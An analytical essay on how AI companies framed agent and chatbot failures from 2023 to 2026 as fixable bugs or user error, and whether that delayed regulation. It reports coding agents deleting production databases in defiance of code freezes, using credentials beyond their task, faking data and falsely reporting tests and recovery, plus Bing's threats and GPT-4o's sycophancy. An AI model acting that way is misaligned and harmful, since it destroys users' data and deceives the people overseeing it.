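# How developers described AI agent failures as fixable bugs, 2023–2026, and whether this held off regulation

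## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

An AI agent is a language model with tools and permissions that let it run commands, edit files and call online services. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Between 2023 and 2026, agents deleted business databases, chatbots flattered their users or produced extremist text, and laboratories reported alarming behaviour in tests. The companies responsible usually announced a product change, or else blamed a customer or an employee. Some people who worry about AI risk think these responses kept governments from reacting, because a repair always seemed to be on its way.

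The essayist Gwern came close to this claim in 2024, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*. Gwern was responding to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Many people say they will take AI risk seriously after a "warning shot", meaning a failure that reveals a danger without doing much damage. Gwern replies that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation, because someone else can see the same event as an "easily patched minor bug of no importance". The patches then make the next episode familiar, even funny, and Gwern thinks the patches to Sydney fixed nothing fundamental.

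Gwern was writing about what observers come to believe, but a claim about governments must also cover what officials do. An official may find a company's explanation weak and still do nothing, or fully accept it and still open an inquiry.

The claim could be true even if nobody lied. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an invented disaster in which an AI system running intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. The first national reports blame a power outage, and an IT worker at another hospital suggests a bad firmware update. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest. The story isn't evidence for the claim, but it illustrates how people can accept a wrong explanation simply because it is familiar and comes early.

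### How an agent comes to hold destructive permissions

When a developer types a request, ordinary code called scaffolding sends it to the model with a list of available tools and the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model before any user writes to it. The model returns text, some of which is a command. The scaffolding runs the command, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats the process until the task ends. Unless someone has built in a check, the scaffolding will run a command to delete a database the same way it runs one to read a file.

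The command runs with whatever access the surrounding account has, which is often extensive. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) describe three developers on one team who had switched off their agents' requests for approval because the interruptions slowed them down. Their work environments also contained credentials for the company's production database, which holds the live data the business runs on. During legitimate debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in that database. The tables were temporary ones that the developers meant to rebuild, so nobody lost anything, but no control distinguished temporary tables from critical ones. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work for a security firm and offer the case as an illustration, without estimating how common it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) includes a practitioner's report that in spring 2026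 an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, and that the backups were unrecoverable because the same credentials gave access to them.

Approval prompts are supposed to catch this sort of failure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one approval prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and people working on somebody else's test project may well click more carelessly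 than they would on their own. Even so, the figures weaken "the user approved it" as an explanation.

An agent mishap here means an event in which an agent caused real loss or unauthorised access that nobody directing it intended. Chatbot failures such as Sydney's fall outside this definition, but they matter to the argument because companies explained them in much the same way.

### Four things that companies call a fix

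Some agent failures are literally bugs. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude Code had a flaw in the code that decides when to ask for confirmation. The flaw had an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, a list of affected versions and a patch. When ordinary code causes a failure, an engineer can remove the cause by changing the code, and check the fix by rerunning the original case.

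Editing a system prompt is quicker but much harder to interpret. Deleting a bad instruction removes the cause if the instruction was the problem, but adding one only suppresses a tendency that comes from training. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the May 2025 change to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, after which Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless habit that came from training: its models kept mentioning goblins because of a reward signal. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found that cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for its coding product Codex. The same post offers a command for users who want Codex to mention the creatures freely, which makes sense only if the habit was still in the model.

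Restricting an agent's permissions limits what it can do without changing the model. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze. Denying it access to live data would have prevented the loss, but would not have made the model any better at respecting a freeze. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: excess initiative, an honest mistake, instructions that an attacker has planted in something the agent reads, and a model pursuing a goal of its own (which the company was not then seeing in practice). Blocking the action works against all four. But an agent that is forbidden one deletion command may still use the same credentials to do the damage another way. Salomon and colleagues therefore argue that the disappearance of one command pattern cannot demonstrate a repair. Demonstrating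 one requires showing that the agent can no longer cause the harmful effect, or that a reliable check comes before it.

Retraining is the only one of the four that changes the model's own tendencies. For later models, OpenAI addressed the cause by removing the goblin-friendly reward and filtering creature words out of the training data. But the cause can be hard to identify. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o "overly flattering" in April 2025, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. A company can also return to an earlier version of the model, which is called a rollback. This removes the behaviour the update introduced but may leave its cause unexplained.

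"We have fixed it" can mean that a company has removed the cause of a failure or that it has blocked one way the failure can happen, and outsiders can rarely tell which. After researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data, Microsoft addressed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues point out that judging the patch would require activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and a record of what Microsoft changed, none of which is public. Reporters and legislators' aides who hear of a fix therefore rely mostly on the company's own account.

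### Explanations, blame and policy windows

Framing an event means describing it in a way that emphasizes some causes and remedies over others. Four explanations recur in the cases. Bug framing describes a failure as a defect with a known cause that a product change removes. User-error framing attributes the failure to a customer's or employee's settings, permissions or instructions. The rogue-employee explanation is a narrower version that blames one person who broke the company's rules. When the behaviour appeared in a laboratory, developers usually say that researchers built an artificial situation that would not arise in ordinary use.

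Any of these explanations may be true, and several can often apply to the same event. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta's superintelligence group. She said that the agent lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history, which is a defect. Someone less sympathetic could say she should never have given it the power to delete her mail. A third person could ask why companies are allowed to sell such a product without a reliable way to stop it, and only this last explanation gives legislators something to act on.

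The political scientist Deborah Stone calls accounts of this kind causal stories, a term from her essay *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*. In a later passage, quoted in Warnement's *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (2015), she describes conflicts over them as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". She sorts the stories into accidental, intentional, inadvertent and mechanical. According to the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories*, she defines mechanical stories as those about things that have no will of their own and are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans". Describing an agent's failure as a bug fits that definition almost word for word. Blaming a rogue employee is an intentional story, but it limits the intention to one person and makes the company almost a victim.

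A promise of repair does one more thing. *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, an article from 1989 on American attitudes to poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism, separates responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. A company that says "this was our bug and we are fixing it" accepts some of the first in order to claim the second. If the claim sticks, officials have no obvious job left. (The article predates all of this by decades, so the application to AI is an analogy.)

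John Kingdon's 1984 theory explains why timing matters. Kingdon described three streams in government: problems, available policies, and politics, meaning party control and public mood. When the streams join, a "window of opportunity" opens briefly and an issue can get onto the agenda. A crisis or disaster can provide the push, which Kingdon called a focusing event. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) repeats his version: a potential focusing event is sudden, relatively rare, harmful or suggestive of future harm, concentrated on a place or a community, and known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until afterwards.

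Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes two strategies for the period after an event. Advocates of change try to attach their proposal to the event before attention fades. Opponents slow the process down until alarm gives way to talk of what action would cost. Promising a fix looks like an easy way to cause that delay, since it asks officials only to wait. This is an inference from research on events such as hurricanes and oil spills, and Birkland did not test it on software.

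The same research also gives a reason for doubt. DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to open policy windows; experience of a problem has to accumulate. On that evidence, we should expect officials to stay silent after one deleted database, whether or not the company issues a reassuring statement. The finding also suggests a subtler version of the claim, that explanations could stop events from adding up if they lead officials to treat each failure as a separate, closed defect.

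### The three links and the ladder

For the claim to hold in a given case, three things must be true.

- Offer: the company put forward the explanation, early enough to affect what officials did.
- Acceptance: journalists and officials took it up. A newspaper that prints a company's statement beside a critic's has reported the explanation without accepting it.
- Lost reaction: officials who would otherwise have acted did not act, and the explanation was the reason.

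Company statements show whether developers described failures as fixable bugs, and press coverage and official remarks are partial evidence of whether others accepted that description. Showing that it held off regulation is much harder, because there must be evidence that a regulatory response was otherwise coming. A dropped bill would count, as would an inquiry that an agency closed, citing the fix, or a comparable failure that drew a response when the developer offered no such explanation. Official inaction alone is very weak evidence.

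"Reaction" also needs breaking up, since a letter from a senator and a treaty are not the same achievement. The steps, roughly from cheapest to most demanding, are:

1. public comment by an official on the event;
2. an inquiry, such as a hearing or a formal demand for information;
3. a bill;
4. enforcement of existing law, by lawsuit, fine or order;
5. a new law or binding rule;
6. talks or agreements between states.

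The order is loose, since an agency can sue before anyone drafts a bill, but it helps avoid overstating the claim. A reassuring blog post might plausibly prevent a letter, but anyone who says it prevented a treaty has to show that a treaty was a realistic possibility.

### What else could explain the silence

The most obvious rival explanation is that the harm was too small to prompt regulation. Kingdon observed that one plane crash with 200 deaths draws more attention than 200 separate car accidents, and agent failures have mostly been like the car accidents, each affecting one firm's data or one person's inbox. Many laws also have a reporting threshold, a level of harm below which a developer need not report an incident and a government has no power to act. If the amount of harm determines whether officials respond, they should respond to a larger incident even when the company calls it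 a bug. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a chance to check this.

A rival explanation is that politics and institutions would have blocked regulation however anyone described the failures. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call policy monopolies, stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who gets access to the institutions that decide it. The political mood was also against regulation for a while. Bracy, in *AI risks are here*, recalls that in 2025 the Trump administration set out to curb federal and state regulation of AI, and that even the European Union introduced reforms to its own rules, before attention returned to concrete risks, especially cybersecurity. If the same legislatures passed laws on other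 harms from AI in the same years, a general blockage cannot be the full explanation. This explanation also overlaps with the claim, because a policy monopoly controls how people define the issue.

The companies may have been right that these failures were fixable bugs. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* defends "muddling through", in which people discover problems at a small scale and repair them as they arise, much as air-crash investigators have made flying safer. If a failure was a defect and the repair removed it, an official who took no further action made a sensible decision. The claim could still be true, since a true explanation can forestall a law as well as a false one can, but there would be no grounds for complaint. Whether this defense applies depends on which of the four kinds of fix the company made and whether the failure came back.

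## Case reports: coding agents that deleted data

When Replit's agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025, the company apologised and listed its repairs, so readers can check each repair against a particular failure. In several later cases, companies instead pointed to a customer's permissions or an engineer's settings.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit's AI agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. The agent builds software from plain-language requests, which users call "vibe coding". Lemkin spent nine days building an app with it and posted on social media as he went. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) is based on those posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, although it had cost him more than $600 on top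 of his subscription in three and a half days. The next day, before he discovered the deletion, he complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had lied about a unit test (an automated check on one piece of code).

The database held 1,206 records of executives and about as many of companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning no more changes without his permission. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so his order was only an instruction typed into a chat, though Fortune described it as a protective measure that the system was under. Nothing separated the agent's workspace from the live data either, because Replit at that time used the same database for preview, testing and production, according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*. Some queries came back empty, and the agent ran destructive commands without asking.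 Tom's Hardware reports that the agent later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and scored its own behaviour 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, because it had destroyed every version and rollback didn't cover databases. This was false, and on 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack, in an article unsympathetic to Lemkin, pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes. On 20 July Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. He also said the agent had created a 4,000-record database of fictional people.

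Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July. He called the deletion "unacceptable", wrote that it should never have been possible, and did not blame Lemkin. His post, which NDTV reproduces in part, promised a refund, a postmortem and changes to the product. Replit gave more details over the next few days.

| What Replit announced | Failure it addressed | What it left |
|---|---|---|
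| Separate development and production databases, with the agent limited to development by default | The agent could delete live data while building | The agent's tendency to run destructive commands without asking |
| Better restore, and access to Replit's documentation for the agent | The false statement that recovery was impossible | Fake data, fake reports and the false account of a test |
| A mode for planning and chat only | Users couldn't discuss an app without risking changes to it | A freeze during ordinary building, which remained an instruction |
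| A refund and a postmortem | Lemkin's trouble, and doubt about the cause | The product, which neither of them changes |

Separating the databases was the strongest of these repairs. SaaStr accepts that limiting the agent's permissions in this way would have prevented the deletion. Replit has since made the change, and its documentation now describes a production database for each published app, separate from the development database. Replit also released the planning mode, as "Plan Mode", according to company announcements that PulseAugur collects.

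The agent's false statements are harder to fix. Better documentation makes sense if the agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had no information to the contrary. But missing documentation doesn't explain the fake reports, and none of the announced changes dealt with those directly. Lemkin seems to have accepted this. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie", that this was as much a feature as a bug, and that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim instead of relying on it. On this view, a sensible user should know about the part of the failure that Replit hadn't fixed.

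People disagreed about whether Replit's repairs were enough. Tom's Hardware thought it sounded as though Replit could never fail so badly again, which is about the best reaction a company could hope for when it describes a failure as a bug. The Stack thought there had hardly been an incident and that the user hadn't read the manual. SaaStr, which had lost the data, was less satisfied on the technical point than Tom's Hardware. It praised Replit's speed but kept insisting that nobody could enforce a code freeze on Replit or any competing platform.

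### PocketOS: nine seconds and three vendors

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 it had a coding agent working on a routine task in staging, a test version of its system. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A third company, Railway, hosted the data. The fullest account of what followed is a long post on X by the founder of PocketOS, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He describes the following sequence:

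1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking anyone, tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which is a block of online storage.
2. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that one program uses to prove to another that it has permission to act. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token for adding and removing web domains.
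3. The agent sent Railway a single delete command. The token carried authority over everything in the account, and Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
4. The volume held the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they vanished as well.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, and he spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

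Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. He agrees with Crane about the sequence of events and concedes that Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the same command sent by a program took effect at once. Railway extended the delay to programs only after PocketOS lost its data. Crane also writes that nobody could limit a Railway token to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that narrower tokens did exist, including some restricted to a single project and environment, but that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and led people towards the broadest kind. Even by Railway's account, a customer could easily create a token that was too broad without knowing it.

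The data was recovered. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the delete command had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science, which published *'I violated every principle I was given'*. However, Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the previous few months, and the practitioner's report in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which appears to concern the same nine-second deletion, calls the backups unrecoverable. Both accounts fit Crane's first post, which he wrote about thirty hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible, so anyone who stopped following the story then could have believed the loss was permanent.

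Anthropic had not answered Live Science's request for comment when the article appeared, and the article quotes nothing from Cursor. Crane writes that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and that in December 2025 a member of its team acknowledged a "critical bug" in how the product enforced its planning mode. In that case, a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent kept running commands. So someone at Cursor had already attributed the failure of one safeguard to a bug. The PocketOS agent reached the data through a stray token, and the planning mode might have worked perfectly, so the deletion doesn't show that the repair failed.

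Many people online blamed Crane himself. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026) takes its title from one such reaction. The argument spread without the three vendors having to make it.

Abdelwahab assures readers that "this issue can't happen moving forward". The 48-hour delay on deletions probably does prevent instant, irreversible deletion through that one route, and it is a real improvement. But it does nothing to stop an agent from using a credential it happens to find for something nobody requested. Abdelwahab partly acknowledges this when he writes that the agent's interpretation of a task can drift and that none of Railway's safety work is finished.

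### Amazon's "user error"

In Amazon's best-known case, in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing arm, allowed the company's own coding agent, Kiro, to make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. An AWS tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The incident did not become public until February 2026. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS had written an internal report on the cause but had not published it, and that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people.

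Amazon responded with a post blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action, and that the interruption had been small. It had also added safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to production systems. The Decoder also quotes the company as saying it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but that in this case an AI agent did.

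The misconfigured permissions were surely a cause, because without them the agent couldn't have deleted anything. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent's choice was a cause in the same sense, because the misconfiguration would have gone unnoticed if the agent had picked a less destructive fix. "User error" fairly describes the permissions, but the only evidence Amazon's post offers for "not AI" is that a human might have done the same. The post doesn't mention what Kiro is supposed to have chosen.

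A second dispute followed in March, about Amazon's shopping site, which had four severe incidents in a week. One lasted about six hours and stopped customers from completing purchases. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also said that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the newspaper had seen both versions.

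Amazon published another correction. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI", and that none of the incidents had involved code written by AI. But Amazon also wrote in the same post that the engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, which is hard to reconcile with a cause "unrelated to AI". The explanation is better where Amazon admits that its own systems let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, which places some of the responsibility on the company.

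The internal note doesn't prove that AI caused the outages. It listed AI-assisted changes as one factor among several, without specifying which incidents they contributed to. Whoever deleted the phrase may have thought it was wrong. Amazon also points out that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. By the definition used here, the March outage wasn't an agent mishap, since the tool gave advice and a person acted on it. Still, engineers read about a pattern extending over months and safeguards that didn't yet exist, while the public read about one mistake by one engineer. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false.

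In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) finds Amazon's response to the outages more revealing than the outages themselves. Corey Quinn advises companies on their AWS bills and has followed AWS for years. He writes that AWS usually handles its failures well, and he can't recall it ever demanding a newspaper correction over a routine outage. When reporters mentioned AI, it published two such demands in three weeks. He complains that Amazon credits AI when work goes well and blames people when it goes badly, after laying off thousands of employees and pressing the rest to use the tools. Quinn is a humorist who has long made fun of AWS, and he doesn't claim to know what caused the outages. But his comparison of how AWS responded to ordinary and AI-related outages is the best evidence in these cases that a company blamed user error to protect a product's reputation.

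### Google's tools and the deletions of 2026

Two of Google's coding agents destroyed users' files in 2025. In July, days after Lemkin's posts, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked. It then gave each file the missing folder's name, so each one overwrote the one before. The agent's last message was that it had failed him "completely and catastrophically". Late in the year, a user of Antigravity, Google's agent-based programming environment, asked for help clearing a project's cache and lost the contents of an entire drive. He had been using a mode in which the agent runs commands without asking. Google said it took the report seriously and was investigating. The user accepted part of the blame, but thought Google was also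 at fault for building a tool that could issue such a command.

Users sometimes take all the blame themselves. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Claude Code to update a website, lost the live site and a database holding years of course material. A small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, quotes Grigorev's conclusion that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. AWS support helped him restore the data. Anthropic hadn't responded to a request for comment by the time the article appeared, and it had little need to defend itself because Grigorev had accepted the blame.

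The deletions continued with newer models. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (the title is the agent's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), presents the case as a lesson in the risks of unlimited permissions. In September a developer claimed that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took the story from a Reddit post that the poster has since removed. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another one. A program that follows such a link while deleting a folder destroys the original files too, a fault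 that careless deletion scripts had long before there were agents.

One reported deletion may not have involved an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had wiped the finished edits of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, after the production company Mastiff gave it access to a server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relayed the claim to English-speaking readers. The season had been due to start on 22 November, and the broadcaster TV4 moved it to 2027. TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). "Human error" could include giving an agent too much access, which is roughly how Amazon used a similar phrase. But *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley,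 2026) reports that TV4 denied outright that an agent had deleted the footage. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated the matter as disputed, which seems right. By then people found it easy to believe that an agent had done it, which makes any single report harder to trust.

Most of these accounts come from only one of the parties involved. The Stack noted that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. SaaStr's account has him warning the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change the code during the freeze, but The Register quotes the same eleven warnings directly after describing the fictional people, so it is unclear what he had forbidden. In his post, Crane quotes a public reply from Railway's chief executive but later complains that the chief executive hadn't responded publicly. None of this suggests that either man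 invented his story, and Replit and Railway both confirmed the central facts. The coverage includes no such confirmation from Anthropic for the 48,000 files, and the original post is gone.

The agents' confessions are even weaker evidence, though they made most of the headlines. Live Science notes that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation. An angry customer demanding an explanation is a strong prompt for an apology. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had panicked, but in the same episode it also wrote, falsely, that rollback was impossible, so there is little reason to rely on its claim of panic. There is a record of the commands an agent ran, but its apology alone doesn't establish why it ran them.

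Case reports are also a biased sample, because people post about spectacular losses and not about the times an agent asked first. Readers can't tell from them how often agents delete data, or what an official would have done if the company had said something else. Incident databases are better suited to counting deletions, though they have their own problems.

### Bad permissions and bad backups

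Security practitioners mainly argue that, without the agent, most of these losses would look familiar to anyone who has run servers. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) collects several versions of this argument, made in response to PocketOS. Everyone quoted works for a company that sells security products and so has an interest in concluding that customers need more security, but the argument is still a good one.

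Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the PocketOS deletion a predictable "access control failure". If an agent can find a token, call a delete function and wipe a production system, somebody has given it privileged access, whatever instructions are in its prompt. Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio says the agent guessed wrong with full administrative rights rather than going rogue, and that the useful question is why anyone gave it those rights without a circuit breaker. On this view, asking what the model "wanted" is a distraction, because a tired employee or a faulty script with the same token could have done the same damage.

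The proposed fixes are also familiar. Guccione would give each agent its own credentials, limited to one task and revoked when the task ends, and would require human approval for destructive commands in production. John Gallagher of Viakoo wants software that checks whether a command is safe before it reaches the live system. An older rule is to keep backups where a failure of the original can't affect them. Separate databases would have saved Lemkin's data, and a delay on deletion would have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption. PocketOS eventually recovered using Railway's offsite copies. If these measures work, firms can adopt them immediately, without waiting for a better theory of how language models behave or for new laws.

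Some practitioners also question the vendors' role. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace argues that many guardrails sold today are suggestions that work only if the model complies, and she asks how much responsibility the companies that supply the models have for building real ones. Guccione adds that bad credentials alone don't explain the failure, because nothing stopped the agent from acting irreversibly on an unverified guess. Gallagher is the practitioner hardest on the customer, writing that PocketOS consciously took a high-risk path by putting an agent in charge of a production database. Crane, however, says his agent was working on a test system and reached the live one with a token he thought worked only for domain names.

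Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls the risk in arguments like Gallagher's a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a highly automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a situation their training had poorly prepared them for.

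For the idea to apply, people must have blamed a human, and that human's control must have been limited. Replit doesn't fit, since the company took the blame itself. Amazon clearly meets the first condition, but the second is uncertain. One of the Financial Times' sources said the engineers let the agent resolve the issue without intervention. That was their choice, but the company was pushing them to use Kiro. Grigorev had real control and gave it up, by his own account. Crane's case falls in between. Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, and Railway admits that its token process was confusing, but Crane kept his latest recoverable copies in one place and left a powerful token in a file the agent could read.

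A user has a great deal of control over an agent while setting it up, when choosing its permissions and deciding whether it must ask for approval, but very little once it is running. Much of the disagreement arises because the user-error framing is based on the first period and Elish's argument on the second. Which is fairer depends on whether an ordinary customer could have known during set-up what a given choice would allow. A developer who turns on a mode labelled as running commands without approval has had some warning, but one who creates a token for domain names has had no warning that it can also delete the company's data.

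Crane answered the people who blamed him by faulting "an entire industry" that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds the means to make this safe. The timing in these cases supports him. Replit was advertising itself as the safest place for vibe coding while its apps kept test and live data in a single database. Railway promoted a new way of connecting AI agents to its platform on 23 April, the day before his data disappeared, and added the delay on programmed deletions afterwards. Amazon's engineers were already using AI when its briefing note described the safeguards for some uses as incomplete. In all three cases, the protection that would have helped was ordinary and well understood, and the company introduced it, or noticed its absence, after something had broken. But three companies are too few to judge an industry by, and a firm that added its safeguards in time would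 not have appeared in the news.

Crane's remedies are much the same as the practitioners'. He wants confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, backups stored away from the original data, published commitments on recovery, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model following its system prompt. He and the practitioners agree on the technical diagnosis but disagree about who should have acted on it. The practitioners mostly address customers, whereas Crane says vendors should have these protections in place before they market such a product at all.

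He asks nothing of any government in his post, although that last demand sounds like a regulation. He contacted lawyers (whose options would depend partly on the vendors' terms of service), invited other customers to come forward, and appealed to founders, engineering leaders and reporters. He also rejects the user-error explanation more forcefully than anyone else in these cases.

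## Company postmortems: Microsoft's Bing in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025

When a chatbot threatens or flatters people, the company has to explain why the model produced those words without a specific command to point to, as there usually is when an agent deletes a database. Microsoft tried to do this in February 2023, days after it opened a new version of its search engine Bing to testers. OpenAI tried in 2025 with a much fuller postmortem, a published account of what failed, why, and what the company changed.

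### Bing's long conversations

The new Bing came with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. *Bing* (Willison, 2023), an early roundup by a software developer, takes its title from one of the chatbot's threats, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". *Bing Unbound* describes two more conversations. The chatbot told a Verge reporter that it had controlled its developers' webcams without their knowledge, and it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other.

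Microsoft responded in a blog post about the first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The company said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give responses outside its "designed tone", and gave two causes. Very long chats could "confuse the model" about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes reflected the user's tone, though Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't run into it.

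Microsoft's post on Bing never mentions threats. Its paragraph on "bugs" covers slow loading, broken links and bad formatting. The alarming conversations appear under the heading "Chat", just after remarks on how much people were enjoying it. Microsoft didn't call the behaviour a bug, but it explained it like one, giving a cause and a change that would address it. It also put a little of the responsibility on users by suggesting they had "provoked" the model.

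About a week and a half into the public test, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that it was limiting users to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start again with an empty context, so the model could no longer use the earlier conversation to compose its replies. Users objected, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six and 60 and planned to allow longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

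A cap on chat length like this one can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong, because it ends the conversation before anything strange is likely to happen. It restricts use, much like denying an agent access to live data. The habit of copying a user's tone comes from the model itself, and a shorter chat only leaves fewer turns in which it can appear. Microsoft told Fortune (2023) that it had also updated the service several times in response to feedback, but did not specify there how the updates changed the model.

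People at OpenAI seem to have seen a broader problem in the episode. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that Bing's behaviour restarted a discussion inside the company about misaligned models and how they might manipulate people. Two years later OpenAI had to explain why its own chatbot agreed with users far too readily, a fault somewhat similar to copying their tone.

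### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them against the facts or their own interests. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

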